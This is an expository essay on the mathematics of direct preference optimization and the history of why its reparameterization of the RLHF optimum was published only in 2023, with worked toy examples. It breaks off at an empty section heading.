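# Why the direct preference optimization reparameterization arrived only in 2023

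## What direct preference optimization is and how it is derived

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University released it on 29 May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They showed that a single ordinary classification loss could replace a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate network to predict human preferences, then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses that the network scores highly.

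The method spread within months. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online RLHF textbook, Lambert lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which proposes one of many later refinements, describes the DPO objective as the foundation of modern preference alignment. Yet the derivation fits on half a page, and its formulas were years or decades old by 2023. Why nobody published it sooner is hard to discuss without first seeing the derivation.

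### The three stages of RLHF

Given a prompt x, a language model writes a response y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a probabilistic rule for choosing actions is called a policy, so in RLHF the model being trained is called the policy.

A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not necessarily answer well. RLHF addresses this problem in stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, clearly describes them. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. The later stages start from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the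 reference model, π_ref.

The next step is to train the reward model, a network r(x,y) that gives a response a single score. It is trained on comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported from early experiments that labelers could not give consistent fine-grained scores. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons.

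Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952 on paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The difference in rewards is the log odds of the preference, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their reward model to predict exactly that quantity. Fitting the network means making the observed choices as likely as possible, that is, minimizing

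L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))],

where y_w is the response that won the comparison, y_l is the one that lost, and E stands for the average over the dataset. Only the difference of two rewards appears in this loss. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, as Ouyang and colleagues note. They fixed the arbitrary level by shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

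The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Reward alone is a poor target, though. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all of its probability on the single best-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse, and they cite cases of it in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. It would happen even with a perfect reward model. So developers subtract a penalty, and for each prompt the objective becomes

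maximize over π:  E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the average now taken over responses that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and β sets its price. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the text on which the reward model learned to score. Ziegler and colleagues add one of their own. Their labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

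A response is a string of discrete choices, so this objective cannot be differentiated directly through the sampled text. The standard tool before 2023 was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO samples a batch of responses, estimates how much better the result was than expected for each token (the token's "advantage"), and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. A clipping rule from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) keeps the method stable. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, pushing it further outward no longer improves the objective. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected result, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains in its summary of PPO. Stiennon and colleagues used a value network as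 large as the policy. A PPO run therefore involves four networks (the policy, value, reference and reward models) and has to generate text throughout. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) identify the value network as a source of extra computation and memory use.

### The optimum

PPO optimizes its objective step by step, but that objective has an exact solution. In a toy case with β = 1, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People prefer them in the opposite order, with exp(r) equal to 1, 2 and 4, so the rewards r are 0, 0.693 and 1.386.

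For a fixed prompt, writing out the KL term puts the whole objective under one average:

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Take out a factor of −β, and write r/β as log exp(r/β) so that it can join the denominator:

−β E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

This is almost a KL divergence already. What stands in the way is that the denominator, although positive, does not add up to one over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Its sum is

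Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

a quantity that has the name partition function from statistical physics. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and in terms of π* the objective reads

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, so changing π does not affect the left-hand term. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. Hence π* is the unique optimal policy.

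In the toy case, multiplying each reference probability by its exp(r) gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. These sum to Z = 1.9, and dividing each by 1.9 gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

| Response | π_ref | exp(r) | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | ln(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 | −0.642 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.744 |

Comparing π* with two other policies at β = 1 illustrates that it is a maximum. At π*, the objective equals ln 1.9, about 0.642. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives an expected reward of 0.485 with no penalty. Always answering C gives the top reward of 1.386 but incurs a penalty of ln 5, about 1.609, for a total of −0.223, which is worse than not training.

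Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, π* is the posterior, and Z is the constant that normalizes it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same short proof "for completeness", as a known result that is mathematically identical to the standard justification of variational inference, a family of methods for approximating posteriors.

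The formula for π* does not by itself provide a model that samples from it. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, which used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, that sum has more than 10^112 terms. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) calls the closed form incomputable for this reason, except for rewards of a very particular shape, but also identifies it as the core observation behind DPO.

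### The inversion

Take logarithms of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This equation is the reparameterization. It rearranges the closed-form optimum, which gives the best policy for a given reward, so that we can start from a policy and find a reward for which it is best. In the toy case, ln Z = 0.642, and adding it to the last column of the table recovers the rewards 0, 0.693 and 1.386.

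Rafailov and colleagues call the part without Z, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the implicit reward, which explains their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Any language model, compared with a reference model, implies a score for every response, based on how much more likely the response is under the model than under the reference. But the inversion does not remove Z(x). Recovering the actual reward of C still requires the number 1.9, and nobody can compute the corresponding number for a real model.

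### The substitution

The Bradley–Terry model never asks for the actual reward of C. It asks by how much the reward of C exceeds that of its rival. Put the inverted equation in place of both rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − β log Z(x)).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms contain only probabilities that can be computed directly from the two language models.

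The log-ratios of C and A in the table differ by 0.744 + 0.642 = 1.386, which is ln 4, the difference between their rewards. We don't need to know Z to get this result, because the optimum multiplies the probability of C by 4/Z and that of A by 1/Z, and Z cancels in the ratio of those factors, leaving 4. The predicted chance that a person prefers C to A is then σ(ln 4) = 4/5 = 0.8, the same as when it is calculated directly from the rewards.

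In practice nobody has π*. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training, π_θ, in its place and chose its parameters θ to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. That is the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The DPO loss has the same formula as the reward-model loss of RLHF, except that the implicit reward replaces the separate network's score. DPO fits a reward model, and the best policy for that reward model is the network being trained. Lambert thinks people often misunderstand this and believe that DPO trains the policy without learning a reward.

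With unlimited comparisons among the three responses, minimizing the loss recovers π*. Suppose people choose C over A four times in five and B over A two times in three. The average loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. For C and A, this means that π(C)/0.2 must be four times π(A)/0.5, so π(C) = 1.6 π(A). The same reasoning gives π(B) = 1.2 π(A). The three probabilities must add up to one, so π(A) = 1/3.8 = 0.263, π(B) = 0.316 and π(C) = 0.421. These are the probabilities under π*, obtained without training a reward network, sampling from the policy or computing the normalizing constant, 1.9. No separate normalization step is needed because a language model's output layer always produces probabilities that sum to one.

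Each gradient update raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) for every pair, with a strength proportional to σ of the loser's implicit reward minus the winner's. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight shrinks as the model learns to order a pair correctly and grows if it orders the pair wrongly. In the toy case, training settles when the 80% of comparisons that C wins against A have weight 0.2 and the 20% that A wins have weight 0.8, because their opposing contributions to the gradient are then equal, at 0.16 each. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model degenerate into repetition.

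Rafailov and colleagues implement the loss function in about ten lines of code. For each comparison, it needs the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under both the policy and the reference model. Lambert notes that because the dataset is fixed, one can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once beforehand and then leave that model out of memory.

The algebra is exact, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability, but it does not guarantee that the optimal policy favours the response people prefer. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the log-probability gap between two responses under π* is their gap under π_ref plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference model gives the preferred response a low enough probability relative to the other, the reward cannot make up for it. If the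 toy reference probabilities are changed to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, people still choose C over A four times in five, but π* gives A a probability of 0.294 and C only 0.235. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough to rule such cases out, and they argue that DPO training can stall with the dispreferred response still ahead, even as the loss falls. That is a serious warning about how a trained model will behave, but the substitution still holds. In the altered example, the log-ratios of C and A still differ by ln 4, and the policy that favours A is also the one that maximises RLHF's objective, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

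### Which step was missing

The derivation has three steps, and someone could have completed any one of them without taking the next. Finding the optimal policy requires a short proof. Inverting that solution takes only school algebra, but it needs a motive, because it expresses the reward, which one wants to know, in terms of the optimal policy, which one is still trying to find. For anyone who has both the inverted equation and the Bradley–Terry loss at hand, substituting one into the other takes a single line.

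The hardest of these steps, finding the form of the optimal policy, was the least novel by 2023. Rafailov and colleagues write that it is "straightforward to show" that the optimum has this form, and they credit earlier work going back to 2007. Ziegler and colleagues printed the formula in 2019, in the same paper in which they fitted a reward model to human comparisons and trained a language model against it with a KL penalty. They used the formula to estimate, by sampling, how far PPO fell short of the best possible policy. No one published the remaining two steps as a way to train a language model until 2023.

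## When each ingredient was available

The wait for DPO lasted seventy years or six months, depending on the starting point. A seventy-year wait would be a puzzle about how statistics and machine learning developed, but a six-month wait would hardly need explaining. Any explanation therefore requires choosing a starting point first.

The oldest ingredient, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952. It entered deep reinforcement learning in June 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They credited Bradley and Terry for their loss and compared the learned reward to a chess player's Elo rating, because in both cases a difference in scores predicts which side wins. The oldest source that the Stanford team behind DPO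 credits for the optimal policy formula is *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007), which treats robot control as a problem in which each action earns its reward immediately.

The later dates belong to language models. They include the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI trained with RLHF.

| Start of the clock | What it added | Time to 29 May 2023 |
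|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Terry, 1952 | Preference as a logistic function of a difference in rewards | about 70 years |
| Peters and Schaal, 2007 | The exponential form of the optimal policy, as DPO's authors credit it | about 16 years |
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Deep reinforcement learning from comparisons | just under 6 years |
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Comparisons, a KL penalty and the formula for the optimum in one language-model paper | 3 years 8 months |
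| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | A public set of 64,832 human comparisons of summaries | 2 years 9 months |
| Korbak and colleagues, May 2022 | The optimum, with its partition function, as the subject of a paper on RLHF | 1 year |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Mass interest in models trained with RLHF | 6 months |

### The paper of September 2019

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote the first paper to include both halves of the later method, a loss on human comparisons and a KL penalty. They are the paper's first two numbered equations and appear on the same page. The comparisons came from the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, which shares three authors with the 2019 paper. The KL penalty came from Jaques and colleagues, who in 2017 had tuned sequence models with rewards based on music theory. Böhm and colleagues also learned a reward for summaries in 2019, using human ratings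 of about 2,500 summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues cite that work as concurrent.

Because the labelers picked the best of four continuations, the comparison loss has four terms in its denominator. In the notation of the previous section, with y_b for the chosen response, it is

L(r) = −E[log(exp r(x,y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x,yᵢ))],

where i runs over the four responses. With two responses instead of four, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. The other numbered equation is the reward with the KL penalty subtracted.

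The optimal policy appears a few pages later, in an unnumbered formula that gives the probabilities only up to the factor Z(x). Ziegler and colleagues needed it for a controlled experiment. They trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews, took its log odds of a positive review as the true reward, and simulated a labeler who always chose the continuation with the higher score. Since they knew the reward, they could estimate what a perfect optimizer would have achieved. They sampled many continuations from the original model, weighted each by exp(r/β), and compared the weighted average reward with what PPO had reached at the same KL divergence. After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate required more samples than they could practically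 draw.

One substitution separates these formulas from a DPO loss. Solving the optimum for the reward and putting the result into the four-way comparison loss gives

L(π) = −E[log((π(y_b|x)/π_ref(y_b|x))^β / Σᵢ (π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x))^β)].

An appendix to the 2023 paper more or less contains this line. It extends DPO from pairs to full rankings, and the first factor of the resulting loss is the same expression. The line does not appear in the 2019 paper.

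The experiment was also feasible in 2019, so a lack of computing power, data or a good enough base model cannot explain why nobody ran it then. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on as few as 5,000 comparisons, all collected in advance using samples from the original model. In 2023 the Stanford team ran a controlled test of DPO by training GPT-2-large, a model of the same size, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The team plotted reward against KL divergence for DPO and PPO, as Ziegler and colleagues had done for PPO and the estimated optimum.

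A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used the pairwise loss and the same KL-penalized reward. Six of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper worked on this one, but its main text does not give the optimal policy. It does give an exact formula for the divergence of best-of-N, a simpler alternative to PPO that samples N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its divergence from the supervised model is log N − (N−1)/N, or about 3.2 for N = 64. When PPO and best-of-N reached the same average reward, PPO had moved further from the supervised model. The optimal policy reaches any given reward with the least possible divergence, so those PPO runs cannot have been optimal. OpenAI thus had evidence from two successive papers that PPO was not reaching the optimum of its objective.

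### Publication, knowledge and use

The table lists when each ingredient was published. Publication dates are the easiest to establish, but they are less informative than the dates when the people who needed an ingredient learned of it or first put it to a new use. People can miss a published result, or know a formula for years and use it for only one purpose.

The availability of the Bradley–Terry model does little to explain the delay. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, had worked with a loss on comparisons for almost six years before DPO.

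OpenAI's team knew the formula for the optimal policy by September 2019, but it is less clear who else in the field did. In May 2022, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for the KL penalty "is not widely understood", and they presented the view of RLHF that follows from the formula as underappreciated. In *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025), Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues called the solution well known and credited it to work by Ziebart from 2010 and to Korbak and colleagues, with no mention of the OpenAI paper. One paper's citations are weak evidence, but they fit the impression that few readers noticed OpenAI's formula, which was unnumbered and part of a side experiment.

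Everyone who applied the formula to RLHF before 2023 seems to have used it in the same direction, to get from a reward to the best policy for it. Ziegler and colleagues used it as a benchmark for PPO, and Korbak and colleagues used it to explain why the penalty works. Korbak and colleagues divide RLHF into fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy against it, and state that they discuss the optimization and take the reward model as given. The DPO substitution joins those two steps, so someone studying only one of them has little opportunity to find it.

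### Which interval is the fair one

The fairest date to measure the delay from is September 2019, three years and eight months before DPO appeared. By then one group had human preference comparisons, the KL penalty, the formula for the optimal policy, a suitable language model and evidence that PPO fell short. The only missing steps were inverting that formula to express the reward in terms of the policy and substituting the result into the preference loss.

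The interval was arguably longer. Christiano and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Wilson and colleagues, which assumed that people judge an agent's behaviour by its distance from an unknown target policy. Wilson and colleagues inferred the target from comparisons and then acted on their best estimate of it, without reinforcement learning. Their method therefore defined a reward through a policy and fitted it to preferences eleven years before DPO. Christiano and colleagues knew the work well, since they modelled their own way of collecting comparisons on it.

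Wilson and colleagues tested their method on simulated feedback, with a target policy built from hand-coded features, and their reward was a distance, not a log-ratio to a reference model. The 2017 setting did not suit the DPO derivation either. Christiano and colleagues did not penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model. They also could not reset their simulations to a chosen state, so the two clips in a comparison usually began from different situations, with different values of Z that do not cancel. Language models removed this difficulty, because a developer can sample any number of responses to one prompt. Most of the delay since 2007 or 2017 was therefore a wait for a problem to which the derivation applies so directly.

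The argument for a shorter interval is that few groups ran RLHF before ChatGPT, so DPO came six months after many capable people first had a reason to want it. This may be right, but measuring the interval this way assumes that a lack of demand caused the delay, which is one of the explanations under test. Some demand also existed earlier. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues listed cost among the limitations of their work. Fine-tuning their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning had taken about 320 GPU-days.

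A more modest argument for a later start is that university researchers had to wait for data. The Stanford team's summarization experiment used comparisons that OpenAI released in September 2020 and GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For a convincing demonstration at that scale, two years is a fairer estimate of the delay than three and a half. But the derivation needed no data, and the small sentiment test needed nothing from after 2019. Ziegler and colleagues had already released code, a 124-million-parameter model and some of their human labels.

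### Three tests for an explanation

With the clock set at September 2019, a proposed explanation has three questions to answer.

Any explanation of why the reparameterization did not arrive in 2019 has to hold for people who had both losses and the optimal policy in the same paper, not just for the field in general. These people knew the formula, so not knowing it can't be the reason. Something may instead have made the last two steps look useless, or kept attention elsewhere.

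The sum in Z(x) could explain why the reparameterization was delayed, but not why it arrived in 2023, because the sum was as impossible to compute in May 2023 as in September 2019. A full explanation must also include what led someone to stop treating it as an obstacle. Other replacements for PPO appeared in the same spring, which suggests that the timing was more than one team's luck.

A good explanation should also account for why the result came from Stanford University, when OpenAI had the formula, the labelers, the models and the computing bills. The general rise in interest after ChatGPT does not explain this, because it reached everyone. One clue is that the DPO paper's statement of contributions credits Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of weighted regression, the family that includes Peters and Schaal's method, as an alternative to PPO. Rafael Rafailov, in discussions with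 Eric Mitchell, proposed autoregressive reward models, which build up a score token by token as a language model builds up a probability, and then derived the objective. A good explanation should make that combination of interests more likely at Stanford than at OpenAI. This is the weakest of the tests, because somebody had to be first and a single discovery cannot rule out chance.

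## The partition function as an apparent obstacle

The most direct explanation for the delay is Z(x). On this account, RLHF researchers knew the formula for the optimal policy but saw that its normalizing constant, Z(x), is a sum over every possible response. They concluded that the formula was only of theoretical interest, because it describes the policy RLHF aims for without giving a way to train it, so they never looked for a way to use it without computing Z(x).

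Rafailov and colleagues come close to endorsing this account. Right after stating the optimum, they write that even with a fitted reward model "it is still expensive to estimate the partition function", which makes the formula hard to use in practice. In the next sentence, which begins with "However", they solve the equation for the reward.

Others working with formulas of this form had given similar warnings. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) multiplies a language model's probability for a text by the exponential of a learned score and divides by Z, just as the RLHF optimum does. The paper calls its Z intractable because the number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the length of the text.

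One cannot always leave Z out, either. The review *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates this with a bell curve of unknown width. As the curve widens, the part of the data's likelihood that comes from Z falls, and the part that comes from the data points rises. Without the part from Z, the best fit would be an infinitely wide curve. Anyone who knows this has good reason to distrust a formula with an unknown Z in it.

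### Why Z is hard to estimate

The number of terms makes the problem look worse than it is. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, and one can estimate an average from a sample. Because Z(x) is an average, it depends only on how the rewards are distributed, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. The estimate is difficult because exponentiating rare, large rewards makes it very noisy.

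Suppose that for some prompt the reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an excellent response with a reward of 20β, and that every other response has a reward of 0. Since e^20 is about 485 million, the excellent response contributes about 485 to Z and all the others together contribute about 1, so Z is about 486. If we estimate Z from 1,000 samples of the reference model, there is a 99.9% chance that every sample has a reward of 0 and the estimate is exactly 1. Otherwise the excellent response appears, almost certainly just once, and the estimate is about 485,000. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate from 1,000 samples is far from 486. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 100 million samples for this one prompt.

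These numbers are more plausible than they look. Rafailov and colleagues used a β as low as 0.05 in their sentiment experiment. At that setting a reward of 20β is 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model people would prefer the excellent response to an ordinary one 73% of the time. Yet the optimal policy gives the excellent response a probability of 99.8%. A researcher who believed the estimate Z = 1 would conclude that the reference model was already optimal.

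Importance sampling, which draws the responses from a different policy π, can help. Each response then contributes π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β) / π(y|x), and the average is still Z. The table shows its effect in the worked case as π becomes more likely to produce the excellent response, with the ordinary responses sharing the remaining probability in their original proportions.

| Probability of the excellent response | Its contribution to the average | Contribution of any other response | Typical error with 1,000 samples |
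|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (the reference model) | 485 million | 1 | the estimate is almost always 1 |
| 1% | 48,500 | 1.01 | 31% |
| 50% | 970 | 2 | 3% |
| 99.8% (the optimal policy) | 486 | 486 | none |

Z is therefore hard to estimate before training and easy to estimate near the end. It is hard at first because the excellent response is hard to find, and every method that starts from samples of the reference model has the same difficulty. PPO would rarely sample that response either, and a DPO dataset of 1,000 samples from the reference model would almost always lack it.

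### Weights on samples

Some researchers who had the formula used it for training without computing Z. The oldest such method in DPO's ancestry is reward-weighted regression, from Peters and Schaal's 2007 work on robot control. It records the current policy's actions and their rewards, then trains the policy to imitate those actions, weighting each by exp(r/β) so that the policy copies higher-reward actions more.

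The toy case from the derivation, with β = 1, shows why this works. Out of 1,000 samples, the reference model produces response A about 500 times, B 300 times and C 200 times. Their weights are 1, 2 and 4, so the weighted counts are 500, 600 and 800. A model that imitates these counts gives A a probability of 500/1,900, or 0.263, B 0.316 and C 0.421, which are exactly the optimal probabilities. The total of 1,900 is Z times the number of samples, but, as with DPO, training doesn't require computing it.

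*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives the general proof for language models. Training on weighted samples minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), while RLHF minimizes KL(π ‖ π*). In the weighted-sample objective, Z(x) appears only as a factor of 1/Z(x), which is constant for a given prompt and so does not change which policy is best.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), a later member of the family, appeared within weeks of OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models. It replaced the reward in the weight with the advantage, the amount by which an action's return exceeds what the policy usually obtains from the same state. Peng, Kumar and colleagues trained simulated characters, including a humanoid that performs a spinning kick, and trained policies on fixed datasets without new interaction. They wanted a method that needs only supervised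 learning and takes a few lines of code, and DPO later appealed for much the same reasons.

Their derivation states the optimum with its partition function Z(s), which depends on the state s, then drops the factor 1/Z(s) in the next line without comment. Because Z differs between states, dropping it gives more influence to states where Z is large. But a policy flexible enough to fit each state separately still reaches the same optimum.

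Weighted regression avoids computing Z, but rare, large rewards remain a problem. In the worked case, 1,000 samples from the reference model would almost always have equal weights, so the policy would learn to copy the reference model. If the excellent response did appear, its weight of 485 million would far exceed the combined weight of the other 999 samples. Peng and colleagues found that weights could occasionally become large enough to make the gradients explode, so they capped the weights.

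### The optimum as a target

A group at Naver Labs Europe treated a distribution of this kind as a target, known up to a normalizing constant, and trained a language model to approximate it.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, began with requirements on a model's output as a whole. For example, every text should be about sports, and half of the texts should mention a female character. Many distributions meet such requirements, and they chose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. It has the form

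p(x) = P(x)/Z, with P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)),

where x is now a text, a is the original model, φ lists the features of the text and λ holds their weights. With r/β in place of λ·φ, this is the RLHF optimum. If the original model mentions a female character in 10% of its texts, the weights must make those texts nine times as probable relative to the rest, because 0.1 × 9 equals the remaining 0.9. Z is then 1.8.

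To train a model towards p, they sampled texts from a proposal distribution q and raised the log-probability of each text in proportion to P(x)/q(x). The exact update uses p(x) instead of P(x), but the two differ only by the factor Z. Using P therefore has the same effect as changing the learning rate, and the update needs no estimate of Z.

In the same passage, Khalifa and colleagues briefly note that P gives the ratio of two texts' probabilities without knowledge of Z. DPO eliminates Z for nearly the same reason. Khalifa and colleagues then turn to the remaining problem of drawing samples from p, for which a ratio is of little use.

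Prompts make this harder because each one has its own constant, and leaving these constants out would give some prompts much larger updates than others. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), which extended the method to tasks such as translation and summarization, therefore estimates Z separately for each prompt. It describes Z as the one term "that remains difficult to evaluate" and estimates it by drawing a batch of responses from the current policy and averaging their importance weights, as in the table above.

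Six months later Z had become useful in its own right. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) observed that updates of this kind are very noisy, as they are in ordinary reinforcement learning. They borrowed that field's standard remedy, which is to subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, from each reward. Here the ratio P(x)/π(x) takes the place of the reward, and its average over the policy's own samples is Z. Subtracting Z from each ratio leaves the average update unchanged, but the update now lowers the probability of texts with below-average ratios, where before it raised the probability of every text sampled. In the worked case, if the policy produces the excellent response half of the time, the ratios of 970 and 2 become roughly +484 and −484. Training became more stable with small batches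 and needed fewer samples. Because Z stays the same while the policy changes, samples from every stage of training can go into one estimate of Z.

The same paper proves that maximizing the RLHF objective and minimizing the divergence from the target have the same solution. According to a footnote, Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy in 2019 "without reference or derivation". Specialists still thought the proof was worth publishing in June 2022, which suggests that fewer people knew the formula than the explanation assumes.

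In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (February 2023), Go, Korbak and colleagues allowed many measures of distance between policy and target, and compared four of them on thirteen tasks. Some of these measures require Z, which they estimated with a running average of the importance weights from all the samples drawn so far. For the divergence that RLHF minimizes, log Z is a constant that averages out of the gradient, leaving the ordinary update for a reward with a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning had therefore already been optimizing towards π* without Z.

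They also checked their estimates in an experiment close to the worked case. A text had a reward of 1 if it contained the word "amazing" and 0 otherwise. The original model, the smallest GPT-2, used the word in about one text in a thousand, so the true value of Z was easy to calculate. With β = 0.1, as in their sentiment experiment, Z would be about 23. The estimates converged to the true value under all four measures, and the models trained with estimates did not differ significantly from those trained with the true Z. One text in a thousand is a much easier case than one in a million, but the experiment shows that Z could be estimated for at least some rewards three months before DPO.

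### Testing the explanation

Researchers used the formula in practice, so the explanation is wrong that they dismissed it as theory. Peng and colleagues trained simulated characters with it, and the Naver group built a series of training methods on formulas of the same form. Some researchers also noticed uses that avoid Z. Weighted regression never computes Z, Khalifa and colleagues left it out of their update, and it drops out of the gradient of the RLHF objective.

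Even standard RLHF included rough substitutes for the partition function term, β log Z. Rafailov and colleagues observe that this term acts as a baseline for the reward, and that leaving it out does not change which policy is best but can make the updates very noisy. PPO's value function can stand in for it. On this reading, earlier projects that shifted their rewards so that human-written answers scored zero were estimating the term from a single sample.

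The May 2022 paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* is the best evidence for the explanation, because Korbak and colleagues knew the form of the optimal policy and had doubts about reinforcement learning, yet still did not reach DPO. They argue that reinforcement learning without the KL penalty ruins a language model, whereas minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. They therefore credit the divergence, and ask whether reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Rafailov and colleagues dispensed with reinforcement learning a year later, but Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and look only for better ways to approximate the policy that follows from it.

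The partition function Z is a poor explanation for why this group stopped there. Tomasz Korbak also co-wrote the papers that estimated Z for each prompt and used it as a baseline, so he had less reason than most researchers to be put off by it. If fear of Z had held the field back, this group should have been among the first to get past it.

Their own writing suggests a different reason. The May paper recommends separating the task of defining the distribution one wants from the task of approximating it, and says that it is "hard to overstate how useful" this separation could be. Khalifa and colleagues also present the separation as a strength of their method. DPO learns what people want and trains the policy in a single step, and researchers who valued keeping the tasks separate had little reason to look for a way to combine them.

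This evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), says that half of its material dates from an internship with Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman. The same few people wrote most of the work on treating the optimum as a target, and they could easily have missed the same things. Peng and colleagues worked on a different problem, in which the environment supplies the reward, so there is no need to infer it from human choices.

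### Computing Z or solving for the reward

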